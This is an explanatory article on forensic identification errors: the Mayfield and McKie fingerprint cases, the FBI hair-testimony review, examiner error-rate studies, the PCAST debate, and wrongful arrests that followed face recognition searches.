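The prints were unusually similar. Green charted 15 points, and FBI examiners later used 10 of them to identify Daoud. These ten had roughly the same positions on both men's fingers, with the same number of ridges between them. The Inspector General found no systematic study of how rare such similarity is. Published examples of lookalike prints from different people showed at most eight or nine matching points in sequence. Moses had never seen two people share eight points, and said many American laboratories were comfortable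 with an identification based on eight.

The Inspector General saw a particular risk in searching a gallery this large, which covered about 470 million fingers. Ken Smith, who spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints against certified examiners, recalled 25 to 30 wrong identifications, all but one of which had started with a computer search. This suggests that such searches are risky, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate because Smith did not count the correct identifications that started the same way.

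Green also reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print. Five of his 15 points did not exist on Daoud's finger. They were blurred or ambiguous places that he interpreted as ridge features after seeing Mayfield's print. Before he saw any suspect's print, he had marked seven features for the computer search. During the comparison he changed the type or position of five of them, which made them fit Mayfield's print better, but four of those five had been right the first time. Green said that he routinely disregarded his original markings at this stage. No FBI rule forbade this, and none required examiners to record what they saw in a trace before looking at a suspect's print. A feature that an examiner copies from the suspect's print will match that print whoever left the trace, so it adds nothing to the likelihood ratio, even though the examiner counts it as support.

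The examiners relied on tiny "Level 3" details that the print was too poor to show reliably. Meagher rated its quality at 2 or 3 out of 10 and saw no usable detail of this kind in it, and Wieners later said, "Level 3 is what betrayed us here." Wieners had found one pair of dots between the ridges "very persuasive". The dots appeared in one of Mayfield's Army prints but not in another impression of the same finger from the same day, nor in the prints from his arrest. The examiners counted the details that agreed and attributed the others to distortion. None of the details they counted matched anything on Daoud's finger.

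The examiners also explained away too many differences. Under the FBI's rule, a single unexplained difference prevents an identification. Green decided that the upper left part of the print came from a second touch, by another part of Mayfield's finger or by another person. That would require the second touch to line up with the first in both ridge flow and pressure. Two points were also 1.52 millimetres apart in the trace but 1.09 millimetres apart in Mayfield's print. Green attributed this to slippage, but some distances were longer in the trace and others, in roughly the same direction, were shorter. Each explanation was plausible on its own, but the examiners did not consider how unlikely it was that all of them were true. If an identification needs five independent explanations, each with a 50% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 3%.

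The fifth cause was that the examiners did not allow for how weak the similarities were. Green correctly identified whether a ridge ended, split or did something else at only three of the ten real points. Two points in the same position are weaker evidence of a match if nobody can tell whether they are the same kind. Counting 15 full agreements therefore overstated the match, even apart from the five points that did not exist.

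The last cause was how the laboratory responded to the Spanish report. It should have asked for the Spanish examiners' reasons and given the prints to someone who had not yet taken a position. The Inspector General blamed this failure on overconfidence in the FBI examiners' skill. Many in the profession had claimed an error rate of zero, and the Mayfield case did not change everyone's mind. *More Than Zero* quotes Massey, who had verified the identification, commenting on the case: "I'll preach fingerprints till I die. They're infallible."

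### Disputed causes

Shortly after the error came to light, the FBI convened seven fingerprint experts to review it. They thought Massey and Wieners had been influenced by knowing Green's conclusion. The Inspector General did not find enough evidence for this. Massey refused to be interviewed and had left no notes, and Moses, who had no FBI colleagues to please, had made the same mistake.

The argument from Moses is weak because he also knew the FBI's answer. He later recalled that, after finding eight points in agreement, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His mistake shows that independence from the FBI was not enough to prevent the error, but it cannot show what an examiner who did not know the earlier result would have concluded. The Inspector General also had wider doubts about verification. Wieners had not had to settle any disagreements between an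 examiner and a verifier since 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The FBI later planned blind verification and other changes to its procedures.

Some of the experts also blamed excessive faith in the computer. The Inspector General disagreed, because Mayfield was only fourth on the list and the examiners knew that most searches identify nobody. A search can mislead an examiner without automation bias, since even someone who doesn't trust its ranking at all can be fooled by a very similar print from the wrong person.

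Mayfield's religion did not affect the original identification, because the examiners did not know it. By the time the Spanish report arrived, they knew that he was a Muslim and had represented a terrorist. Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a character from washing machine advertisements. The Inspector General concluded that this contextual bias probably contributed to the laboratory's failure to reconsider the identification, but was not the main reason.

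The FBI was wrong when it first publicly attributed the error to a poor image. The image met the profession's standard for resolution, and the Inspector General's consultants said that an examiner could have identified Daoud from it.

### Shirley McKie and the Fingerprint Inquiry

In Scotland a similar dispute lasted for more than a decade. According to the Open University, it began in 1997 with the murder of Marion Ross in her home in Kilmarnock. Four examiners at the Scottish Criminal Record Office attributed a print on a door frame in the house to Shirley McKie, a detective constable on the case. McKie said she had never been inside. After she repeated this under oath at the murder trial, prosecutors charged her with perjury.

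A jury acquitted McKie in 1999, after two American examiners testified that the print was not hers. Ministers accepted that it was not in 2000, after a police inspectorate review, but the examiners who had made the identification stood by it. McKie received a £750,000 settlement in February 2006, according to the news account *Scotland* (2011). The government did not admit liability. It also refused calls for a public inquiry, according to a news report preserved by News Sniffer.

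A later government announced an inquiry in March 2008 under Sir Anthony Campbell, a retired appeal judge from Northern Ireland, who reported in December 2011, according to Access to Law's *Fingerprint Inquiry*. He found that the examiners had been wrong about McKie. He blamed human mistakes and inadequate procedures and found no evidence of a conspiracy against her, the Open University reports. Campbell also found that examiners had misidentified a second print, which prosecutors had used to convict David Asbury of the murder. Asbury had spent about three years in prison, and an appeal court had quashed his conviction in 2002.

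Campbell made 86 recommendations. The best known is that courts should treat fingerprint evidence as opinion, not fact. He also told examiners to stop claiming 100% certainty. Examiners were so used to certainty, and so seldom challenged, that they were "ill-equipped to reason their conclusions", according to the report that News Sniffer preserved. Campbell also warned that examiners had too little objective evidence about how rare particular features are, in a passage quoted in comments on a draft standard published by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences.

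The lack of data on rarity is a good reason to call a fingerprint examiner's conclusion an opinion, because the strength of a match depends on how rare the shared features are. But a jury can't tell from the word "opinion" how reliable that judgement is. Campbell saw no reason to think fingerprint comparison inherently unreliable, but his inquiry did not measure how often examiners are wrong.

Scotland's forensic service has since implemented all the relevant recommendations, according to the official review described in *Police Scotland 'failing to take fingerprints of thousands of people arrested'* (Jacques, 2026). In that review, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner (2026) repeats that fingerprint evidence is opinion, but says in the same passage that the sequence of features is unique to each person and that, where two impressions agree, it can be "reliably established" that they come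 from one person. The uniqueness of fingers doesn't support that conclusion on its own, since four experienced examiners could not tell Mayfield's finger from Daoud's using a poor print.

### The FBI's review of hair testimony

The third inquiry examined what experts had told juries. Until the FBI began routine DNA testing of hair around 2000, its examiners compared hairs under a microscope by colour, thickness, pigment and similar features. They could properly report that a hair was consistent with a suspect's, but not how strong this evidence was, because nobody knew how many other people had hair that would look the same.

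The case of Santae Tribble shows what could happen when a court overlooked this. In 1980 a jury in Washington convicted him of murdering a taxi driver, after an FBI examiner linked him to a hair in a stocking mask. The prosecutor suggested there might be one chance in ten million that the hair was someone else's. Tribble spent 28 years in prison. In 2012, DNA tests of 13 hairs from the mask found that none was his and that one came from a dog. The FBI and the Justice Department announced a review the same year, after several such cases and reporting by the Washington Post.

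The reviewers searched for cases from before 2000 in which FBI examiners had linked a hair to a defendant, rather than drawing a random sample. They found nearly 3,000 possible cases and asked police and prosecutors for the transcripts. Two organisations that work on behalf of defendants, the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, took part and agreed the scoring rules with the government.

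Reviewers counted testimony as flawed if it contained any one of three kinds of error. The examiner might have claimed or implied that a hair came from one person and nobody else, given a probability or other statistical weight that no data supported, or cited long experience as though it measured the strength of the match. An examiner made the third error if, for example, he told the jury that he had hardly ever confused two people's hair in thousands of comparisons.

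The FBI announced its first results in April 2015, after reviewing about 500 cases. In 268 of them an examiner had given evidence against the defendant at trial, and the testimony was flawed in 257, or 96%. At least 35 of the 268 defendants had received death sentences, and reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. States had already executed nine of these defendants, and five others had died on death row. The review covered the work of 28 examiners, 26 of whom had made flawed statements in testimony or reports.

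The 96% figure measures how often examiners claimed more than their method could support, which is a failure of calibration. It does not measure how often they matched a hair to the wrong person, since an examiner can overstate a correct match or carefully describe a wrong one. The figure also covers only cases that ended in conviction and for which the reviewers had obtained records. Even so, with 26 of 28 examiners involved, overstatement was clearly a general practice rather than the carelessness of a few people.

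The government notified prosecutors and defendants in 46 states and the District of Columbia. It offered free DNA testing if a court or prosecutor requested it, but many defendants could not use the offer because the hairs no longer existed. In federal cases it also agreed not to argue that a defendant had appealed too late, but that promise did not bind the states. The Justice Department had handled an earlier review, begun in 1996, much worse. It sent its findings to prosecutors, and many of the defendants never heard about them.

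### How institutions came to admit their errors

| Case | How the error came to light | When the institution admitted it | Main costs to the people accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayfield | Spanish police disagreed, then identified another man | 2004, about six weeks after the Spanish report | Two weeks' detention and secret searches |
| McKie | McKie denied it, and defence experts supported her | Ministers in 2000, the forensic service in 2011 | McKie's perjury trial; about three years in prison for Asbury |
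| FBI hair testimony | DNA tests cleared prisoners, and journalists investigated | 2015, at least 15 years after the testimony | Long prison sentences, including for people later proved innocent |

In each case, internal checks confirmed or missed the error, and the decisive challenge came from outside the laboratory. The FBI dismissed the correct Spanish report of 13 April and admitted the Mayfield error only after the Spanish police produced a better match. Its fairly quick admission therefore doesn't show that it was more open to criticism than the Scottish examiners. They never had to explain why someone else matched the print on the Kilmarnock door frame better, because nobody ever found the person who left it.

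The US government later gave Mayfield $2 million and an apology. McKie received a personal apology from the chief constable in April 2012, six years after her settlement. One of the Scottish examiners, who had refused early retirement, lost her job but won an unfair dismissal case, according to the Open University. Most of the defendants in the hair cases had to go back to court themselves to seek a remedy.

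Inquiries like these start from known errors, and many similar errors would never come to light. In a burglary case, a foreign police laboratory does not usually re-examine the evidence, and the real burglar's prints may not be on file anywhere. The Inspector General called it "good fortune" that the FBI eventually saw the prints of both Mayfield and Daoud. Daoud's were on file in Spain because of an immigration violation.

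## Error-rate studies of examiners and the dispute over what they may claim

Researchers measure how often examiners make mistakes like the Mayfield identification by giving them pairs of prints whose true sources only the researchers know. Such a *black-box study* records the examiner's conclusion but not how the examiner reached it. An examiner makes a *false positive* error by identifying two prints as coming from the same person when they came from different people, and a *false negative* error by excluding the person who left the trace.

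### The FBI-Noblis study

In 2006, an internal FBI committee recommended a black-box test of fingerprint examiners, according to the National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022). The FBI carried out the test with Noblis, a non-profit research organisation, and Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues published the results in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011).

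The 169 examiners had a median of ten years' experience, and most were volunteers. Each received about 100 pairs from a pool of 744. In 520 pairs both prints came from the same finger. The other 224 were difficult pairs from different people, which the researchers had found by searching the FBI's gallery of 58 million people. For each pair, the examiner first decided whether the trace was good enough to use, then saw the known print and chose identification, exclusion or inconclusive. Examiners could not return to an earlier pair.

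The examiners made six false positives in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, a rate of 0.1%. False negatives were far more common. They occurred in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger, and 85% of the examiners made at least one false negative. Ulery and colleagues suggest that the difference is partly due to a professional culture that treats a false positive as the worse error.

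No two examiners made the same false positive, and in five of the six cases a large majority of those who saw the pair correctly excluded it. Four of the five traces involved came from galvanised metal, where the laboratory's processing often left the ridges light instead of dark. The examiners disagreed more about when to reach a definite conclusion. One did so on 7% of the pairs of prints from different people, and another on 96%. Chance accounts for some of that spread, because each examiner saw only about 33 such pairs.

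How far these rates apply to casework is uncertain. The National Institute of Justice describes them as an upper limit, because the researchers chose hard pairs and left out the second examiner who would normally verify an identification. But the participants knew they were taking a test and had no case information that might bias them, so their error rate could also be lower than in ordinary work. Which effect is larger can't be determined from the study. The participants also weren't a random sample of the profession, because there is no list of American examiners from which to draw one.

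The National Institute of Justice also misreads the 0.1% as one wrong answer in every 1,000 identifications, when it is a share of the comparisons between different people. The share of identifications that are wrong depends on how often the examiner is looking at the right person's print. In this study that was 59% of the time, and 0.2% of identifications were wrong, so the mistake makes little difference. It can matter much more when an examiner works through a candidate list. If an examiner checked all 20 candidates from each of 1,000 searches, and half the lists contained the right person, the study's rates would give about 309 correct identifications and 29 false ones, so nearly 9% would be wrong. The real figure is probably lower, because candidates far down a list are easier to dismiss than the lookalikes in the study.

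### A newer test with closer non-matches

The FBI has since replaced its search software and added many more people to the gallery. Both changes help find the right person, but they also tend to produce closer lookalikes when that person is not in the gallery. The instructions for the *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 Study* (2022) give this as the reason for a new test.

*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a study that assigned 156 examiners 100 pairs of prints each, 20 from the same finger and 80 from different people. To and Cuellar (2026) explain in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that the examiners did not know these proportions.

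| Examiner's answer | Same finger (2,830 answers) | Different people (11,394 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Trace or known print of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the better lookalikes had raised the false positive rate. They suggest that precautions some agencies take with database searches may be working, though the study did not compare agencies with and without them. One examiner made more than half of the false positives. An average over 156 people is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the person giving evidence in a particular trial, who may be much better or worse than average.

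Although the false positive rate was still very low, about 1.3% of identifications in this study were wrong, compared with 0.2% in 2011. The share was higher mostly because four in five pairs came from different people, which gave examiners many more chances to make a false identification.

About 9% of the planned answers are missing because some examiners did not finish. If those examiners were less accurate than the ones who finished, the published error rates are too low. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* treats missing answers as a statistical problem in their own right.

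Some pairs of prints have much higher error rates than these averages. Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues (2022), in *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training*, describe one pair from different people that 11 of 124 examiners wrongly matched in a 2013 study. Three of 29 experienced examiners made the same mistake in another study, and in a compulsory test at 125 Chinese agencies the error rate on this pair was 15.9%. The error rate on a new pair in the Chinese test was 28.1%.

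Researchers chose these pairs because they were so close, so the rates don't describe ordinary casework. But they do make one result from the larger studies less reassuring. In those studies, no second examiner repeated a false positive, so Ulery and colleagues expected blind verification to catch this kind of error. But if 28% of examiners would wrongly identify a particular pair, a second examiner has a substantial chance of making the same mistake, even without knowing what the first one decided. To help examiners practise on such prints, Eldridge and colleagues built a library of about 5,500 traces from 100 donors, together with the closest non-matches from several police databases.

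### How inconclusive answers change the error rate

An inconclusive answer is an abstention, and researchers disagree about whether to count it as correct, wrong or neither. Suppose two examiners each compare 1,000 pairs of prints from different people, with these invented results:

| | Examiner A | Examiner B |
|---|---|---|
| False identifications | 10 | 10 |
| Exclusions | 890 | 190 |
| Inconclusive answers | 100 | 800 |
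| Error rate, all comparisons | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Error rate, definite conclusions only | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| Error rate if inconclusive answers count as errors | 11% | 81% |

B's false positive rate can be 1%, 5% or 81%, depending on how it is counted. PCAST (2016), a council of scientists that advised the US president, preferred to count only definite conclusions, reasoning that a jury will usually hear about a comparison only if it led to a definite conclusion.

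This is a reasonable argument, but the resulting rate can mislead a jury about the strength of an identification. Suppose A and B also compare 1,000 pairs from the same finger and each identify 600 of them. Either examiner is then 60 times as likely to report an identification when the prints came from one person as when they came from two. B's identifications are therefore as strong as A's, even though the rate based on definite conclusions makes B look nearly five times worse. B's fault is that he rarely clears an innocent person. Publishing the full table of answers avoids the problem, since a reader can calculate the likelihood ratio for each answer without deciding whether an inconclusive answer is an error.

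In the FBI-Noblis study, dropping the 455 inconclusive answers hardly changes the false positive rate, which goes from 0.15% (six errors in 4,083) to 0.17% (six in 3,628). The choice of denominator matters more for false negatives, especially in comparisons between studies. The newer study's false negative rate of 4.2% is a share of all pairs shown, including those the examiner judged unusable, so the comparable figure for 2011 is 5.3% rather than 7.5%. If only definite conclusions are counted, the rates are about 11% in 2011 and 6.3% in the newer study. The rate falls under all these calculations, but the size of the improvement varies.

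Inconclusive answers also carry some information. In a test of 228 firearm examiners, *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* found them more often when the cartridge cases came from different guns, so an inconclusive result slightly favoured the suspect. In the newer fingerprint study, they were more common for prints from the same finger (17.5%) than for prints from different people (12.9%). A lawyer who treats "inconclusive" as neutral may therefore be wrong, and which side the mistake favours depends on the discipline.

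### Whether confidence tracks accuracy

For exclusions, examiners had a fairly good sense of when they might be wrong. Ulery and colleagues asked them to rate the difficulty of each comparison, and the exclusions they rated easier were more often correct. But 13 of the 450 false negatives came from comparisons they had rated very easy or obvious.

The evidence on identifications is less encouraging, but it is limited. Examiners had rated only two of the six false positives as difficult, and six errors are too few to estimate how accuracy changes with confidence. This gap matters because a jury is far more likely to hear an examiner express confidence in an identification than in an exclusion.

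An examiner may find a comparison hard and still feel sure of the result, so difficulty is also not quite the same as confidence. The draft instructions for the newer study included a more direct question about how surprised examiners would be if another qualified examiner, checking the pair blind, reached a different conclusion. This measures expected agreement, which is closer to confidence, although examiners can also agree on a wrong answer.

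Examiners' memories are a poor guide to their error rates. In the 2011 study, 65% said they had never, to their knowledge, made a wrong exclusion since training, and those who knew of past errors did neither better nor worse on the test. Many laboratories do not check exclusions, so an examiner may never hear about a mistake. Years of experience did not predict accuracy either. Certified examiners reached more definite conclusions than uncertified ones but were about as accurate.

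Examiners sometimes change their conclusions when they judge the same prints again. According to PCAST, 75 examiners rejudged some pairs after about seven months and repeated 85–90% of their definite conclusions, but only about 30% of their false exclusions. Examiners also rejudged four pairs on which they had made false positives, and none repeated the error. Many mistakes therefore seem to be lapses that a careful second look would often catch, rather than fixed misreadings of a print.

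### The 2009 and 2016 reports

These studies began to fill a gap that the National Academy of Sciences had described in 2009, after a committee of its research council reviewed the forensic sciences at the request of Congress. According to Bloomberg Law's *Toward a More Critical Application of Daubert in Criminal Cases*, the committee concluded that nobody had shown that any method except nuclear DNA analysis could consistently and reliably connect a trace with one specific person. Fingerprint examiners had claimed in court for decades that they could do this. The committee also criticised federal judges, who are supposed to keep unreliable expert evidence from juries, for applying no consistent standard in criminal cases, as Thompson, Black and colleagues (2017) recount in *Latent Fingerprint Examination*.

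Seven years later, PCAST reviewed the tests that had followed. It found fingerprint comparison "foundationally valid", meaning examiners as a group can give correct answers at a known and useful rate under test conditions. It also found the false positive rate substantial and probably higher than jurors expect. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified that the error rate was one in 11 million cases.

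PCAST considered only two studies designed well enough to support an error rate for jurors. One was the FBI-Noblis study. *Reliability of the ACE-V Process* describes the other, in which the Miami-Dade police tested 109 examiners on 80 traces. The examiners made 42 false positives in 995 definite conclusions about prints from different people.

| Study | Observed rate | PCAST's upper bound |
|---|---|---|
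| FBI-Noblis | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade, without apparent clerical errors | 1 in 137 | 1 in 73 |

The upper bound allows for the possibility that a study found few errors by chance. If the true error rate were 1 in 306, a study the size of FBI-Noblis would produce about 12 errors on average, and six or fewer only about 5% of the time. PCAST wanted jurors to hear the upper bounds from both studies, 1 in 306 and 1 in 18. It preferred them to the observed rates because it was mainly worried about underestimating the risk to a defendant.

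The press soon reported 1 in 18 as the error rate for fingerprint comparison. Christophe Champod, a forensic scientist at the University of Lausanne, called this "ridiculous", and *On a "Ridiculous" Estimate of an "Error Rate for Fingerprint Comparisons"* (2016) supports him on the grounds that 1 in 18 is the upper bound from whichever of two studies had the higher error rate, and that 35 of that study's 42 errors looked like clerical slips. PCAST had already argued that researchers should not remove errors after seeing the results. The study's researchers could not be certain which errors were clerical, and a clerical slip can also send the wrong person to jail. But a verifier would probably catch slips more often than misjudgements, so 1 in 18 is a poor estimate for identifications that a second examiner has independently checked.

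PCAST's bounds can also err in the other direction by understating uncertainty, because they treat the comparisons as independent, as if every examiner were equally likely to make a mistake. When one examiner makes most of the errors, as in the newer study, the true rate across the profession depends on how many similar examiners there are.

### The Justice Department's reply

The Justice Department rejected PCAST's recommendations in 2016. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the existing legal standards rested on "sound science and sound legal reasoning", as Reason reported. PCAST then invited the department to name any well-designed studies PCAST had missed, and recorded in an addendum that the department had none to add.

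The Department of Justice replied more fully in a January 2021 statement, arguing that science has no single accepted way to validate a method, whereas PCAST had insisted on a fixed set of nine design criteria. The department also argued that no one error rate applies to every laboratory, examiner and case. The Innocence Project (2021) asked the department to withdraw the statement.

The newer fingerprint study supports the department's point about error rates, since one participant made most of the false positives. But that doesn't justify giving a jury no error rate. If examiners differ so much, a court has more reason to ask how the examiner in the case performs on realistic tests, and PCAST had asked for that information.

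The department had also told PCAST that when a second examiner checks the first one's work, their error rates should be multiplied. This would be correct only if their errors were independent. In the FBI-Noblis study, a single examiner wrongly excluded the right person in 5.3% of the pairs shown. Multiplying the rates predicts that two examiners would both do so in 0.3% of pairs. Ulery and colleagues estimated 0.85%, which is still far below 5.3% but about three times the prediction, because some pairs mislead many examiners.

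The department's rules on testimony are stricter than its replies to PCAST might suggest. Its *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports*, introduced for fingerprints in 2018, lets an examiner report an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. Examiners may not claim that their method is infallible, that they have ruled out every other person as the source, or that the number of comparisons in their career measures their accuracy. The last claim was one of the errors in the FBI's old hair testimony. The rules do not require examiners to volunteer an error rate, and they apply only to the department's own examiners, while state and local laboratories handle most American cases.

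### Three ways to report a match

The best argument for a plain categorical conclusion is that trained examiners are usually right when they reach one. In the FBI-Noblis study, 99.8% of identifications were correct. Examiners can say "inconclusive" when they are unsure, and the defence can question them about error rates at trial. A published average might mislead the jury, since it combines results from clear and smudged prints and from careful and careless examiners.

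A court can't tell from the word "identified" how much evidence the examiner required. Examiners differ in this, and the same examiner may require less when the rest of the case looks strong. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* objects to this shift because examiners know the rest of the case mainly from police and prosecutors, whose account may be slanted. It asks examiners who adjust their threshold to disclose that they have done so. Otherwise, a jury may count the other evidence twice, once directly and once through the examiner's conclusion.

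PCAST's proposal keeps the categorical conclusion and adds an error rate. This can be done now with existing data, and it corrects the belief that fingerprint examiners never err. But the rate is an average over many prints, and it is easy to confuse with the probability that a particular identification is wrong, a mistake the National Institute of Justice made. A court would also have to decide which study to quote, and the two upper bounds PCAST chose differ by a factor of 17.

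Reporting a likelihood ratio instead of a category would let the court use weak evidence that categories discard. In the FBI-Noblis study, examiners could mark a comparison as inconclusive but with corresponding features. Based on the published percentages, that answer was about 3 times as probable for prints from the same finger as for prints from different people, whereas an identification was about 400 times as probable. A juror told only "inconclusive" would not know that the evidence pointed slightly towards the suspect. A ratio could also distinguish an excellent print from a barely adequate one when an examiner would report both as identifications.

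For fingerprints, however, the data for such ratios are mostly missing. Thompson and colleagues, writing for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, accept that ridge patterns vary greatly between people but find no adequate basis for saying how rare a particular set of features is. This lack of data also undermines the categorical conclusion. Carnegie Mellon University, describing their report, calls it scientifically baseless to claim that an examiner has narrowed the possible sources to one person. The average ratio of 400 comes from the examiners' verdicts and would be the same for every identification, so it cannot replace a ratio based on how rare the features are.

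Software that interprets DNA mixtures still needs testing. In a New York murder case, two programs reached different conclusions about whether a mixed sample could include the defendant's DNA, and the judge excluded the evidence. In 2016 PCAST accepted some of these programs for mixtures of three people if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA, and wanted more evidence for harder mixtures.

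Likelihood ratios are the best of the three where a laboratory has enough suitable data to calibrate and test them. For a fingerprint examiner without such data, a categorical opinion accompanied by the results of relevant studies is more honest than either an unqualified identification or an invented number. The examiner's own results on realistic tests would be more useful than the results of those studies.

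### Courts and standards bodies

American courts have generally admitted fingerprint identifications and have used the FBI-Noblis study as a reason to do so. Soon after the study appeared, a federal judge cited its 0.1% false positive rate when refusing to exclude a fingerprint from the trial of Donny Love, who had organised the bombing of a San Diego courthouse. According to the National Institute of Justice, judges in two later murder cases also relied on the study.

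Courts have been harder on firearms evidence. In 2019 a federal judge noted a study in which examiners wrongly matched ammunition about once in 46 comparisons, and allowed the expert to say only that the marks were consistent with the gun. HSToday's *Justice Department Disagrees with Forensic Statements in 2016 President’s Council of Advisors* reports that several other courts cited PCAST when they limited such testimony. Maryland's highest court went further in 2023 and ruled that an examiner should not have told a jury, without qualification, that bullets came from the defendant's gun. The judges were concerned, among other things, about how the studies had counted inconclusive answers.

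The federal rule on expert evidence became stricter in December 2023. The side that calls an expert must now show that the opinion more likely than not reflects a reliable application of the method. The official note to the change advises forensic experts not to claim absolute certainty if their method is subjective. Neither the rule nor the note requires an error rate or a likelihood ratio.

Standards bodies have moved further towards likelihood ratios, at least in their wording. Under the international standard ISO 21043, whose part on interpretation appeared in 2025, examiners consider how probable the findings would be if each competing explanation were true.

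The standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences combined the two approaches in its 2021 definitions, which the instructions for the 2022 study reproduce. Under these definitions, an identification means "substantially stronger support" for one source than for two. Examiners may also report an inconclusive result with similarities or with dissimilarities, and say whether the support is weak, moderate or strong. The board did not attach a number to "substantially", so two examiners with very different thresholds can both report an identification under the same standard.

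## Wrongful arrests that began with a face recognition search

Unlike researchers who test fingerprint examiners on prints from known people, detectives working from a face search don't know the right answer, so a false match usually comes to light only after they have arrested someone. By June 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) knew of 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after relying on an incorrect face recognition result, according to its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026). The ACLU has represented several of them, and most accounts of these arrests come from the people arrested and their lawyers. Their claims about an officer's knowledge or motives are allegations unless the police have admitted them or a court has ruled on them.

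### Robert Williams, Detroit

In 2018 a man stole designer watches from a shop. Face recognition software later flagged Robert Williams's driving licence photograph as a likely match, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake launches $10 million* (2026). Robertson reports in *Detroit man sues police for wrongfully arresting him based on facial recognition* that the search used a "bad source photo". Police put Williams's picture in a photo line-up, arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

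During questioning, Williams learned that he was under arrest solely because of a "facial recognition lineup", as TechSpot puts it.

The case became public in June 2020, before the cases of two men whom police had arrested earlier. Detroit's police admitted the mistake. Since settling his lawsuit, they no longer let officers request an arrest warrant based only on a face search and a line-up.

### Robert Dillon, Florida

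The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in Robert Dillon's lawsuit, gives a much fuller account of how a search led to an arrest. It is one side's version, but it quotes police notes and the warrant application.

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The restaurant's cameras filmed him, but instead of copying the video, an officer apparently used his phone to photograph the footage on a computer screen. The investigator sent these pictures to neighbouring forces. The pictures were low-resolution, and the man's face was turned and partly in shadow.

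A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a search and emailed the result to the investigator, who wrote that the photos had "revealed a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon". According to the complaint, the sergeant did not mention how poor the probe image was, how many candidates the software had returned or how they had scored. He also did not warn that the result was only an investigative lead.

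The 93% was a similarity score, not the probability that Dillon was the culprit, which also depended on the size of the gallery. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), the original complaint in the lawsuit, said the search used FACES, a Florida system that held over 38.5 million images in 2022. If one in every million images of other people scored 93% or more, a search of that gallery would produce about 38 of them. Even if the culprit also scored that high, the chance that any given candidate was the culprit would be under 3% without other evidence. The amended complaint no longer says that the search used FACES, so it is unclear which algorithm produced the 93%.

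The investigator called Dillon the day he received the result. Dillon lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. He said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, though he had passed the exit on the highway, and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The investigator replied that he was convinced it was Dillon and, according to the complaint, never recorded the call.

In January 2024 another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, but nobody showed any to the girl. The manager had been busy during the incident and had not heard everything the man said. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure".

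The manager had also told the investigator that the man was a regular customer, which made her choice of Dillon from the line-up much weaker evidence than it looked. A regular customer would almost certainly not live 300 miles away, as Dillon did. If she was wrong about the man being a regular, she knew him less well than she thought, and there was less reason to trust her choice. Licence plate readers did not detect either of Dillon's vehicles in the county during the three days around the incident, but this was only weak evidence in his favour, since he could have travelled another way.

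The case then lay idle for six months. On 31 July the investigator applied for a warrant. His application repeated the "93% match" and pointed out that the manager had chosen the same man as the software, as if two independent sources agreed. According to the complaint, it left out:

- Dillon's denial and his description of his scar
- the manager's remark about a regular customer, and how far away Dillon lived
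- the licence plate search
- the quality of the probe
- the police department's own rule that face search results are "strictly investigative leads".

A judge signed the warrant the next day. A sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August. He spent the night in jail, then borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get out on bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest. The complaint incorrectly lists 69 days.

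Jacksonville Beach police responded that they submit all warrant requests to the State Attorney's Office and that it was "solely their decision" whether to proceed. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose own sergeant had reported the "93% match", said he would "probably kick" an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as probable cause. After Dillon sued, the sheriff's office that runs FACES said that results are never "matches" and that the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong. Each agency described a safeguard that someone else should have applied. According to the complaint, none had apologised by July 2026.

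### Angela Lipps, Tennessee and North Dakota

In April and May 2025 a woman used a fake US Army identity card to take tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the card's photograph through their own face recognition software. The software pointed to a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

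West Fargo police passed the name to Fargo's detectives, who wrongly assumed that the search had also used the banks' surveillance pictures. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, explained this months later in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). The mistake would have mattered even if the software had been perfect, because a fraudster can put anyone's picture on a fake card, and a correct match would show only whose picture it was.

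The Fargo detective then looked at Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photograph. According to a local news report reposted online by the user rainwall, he wrote in the charging document that she appeared to be the suspect based on her facial features, body type and hair. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* reports that charging documents also said the software had identified the woman in the surveillance videos.

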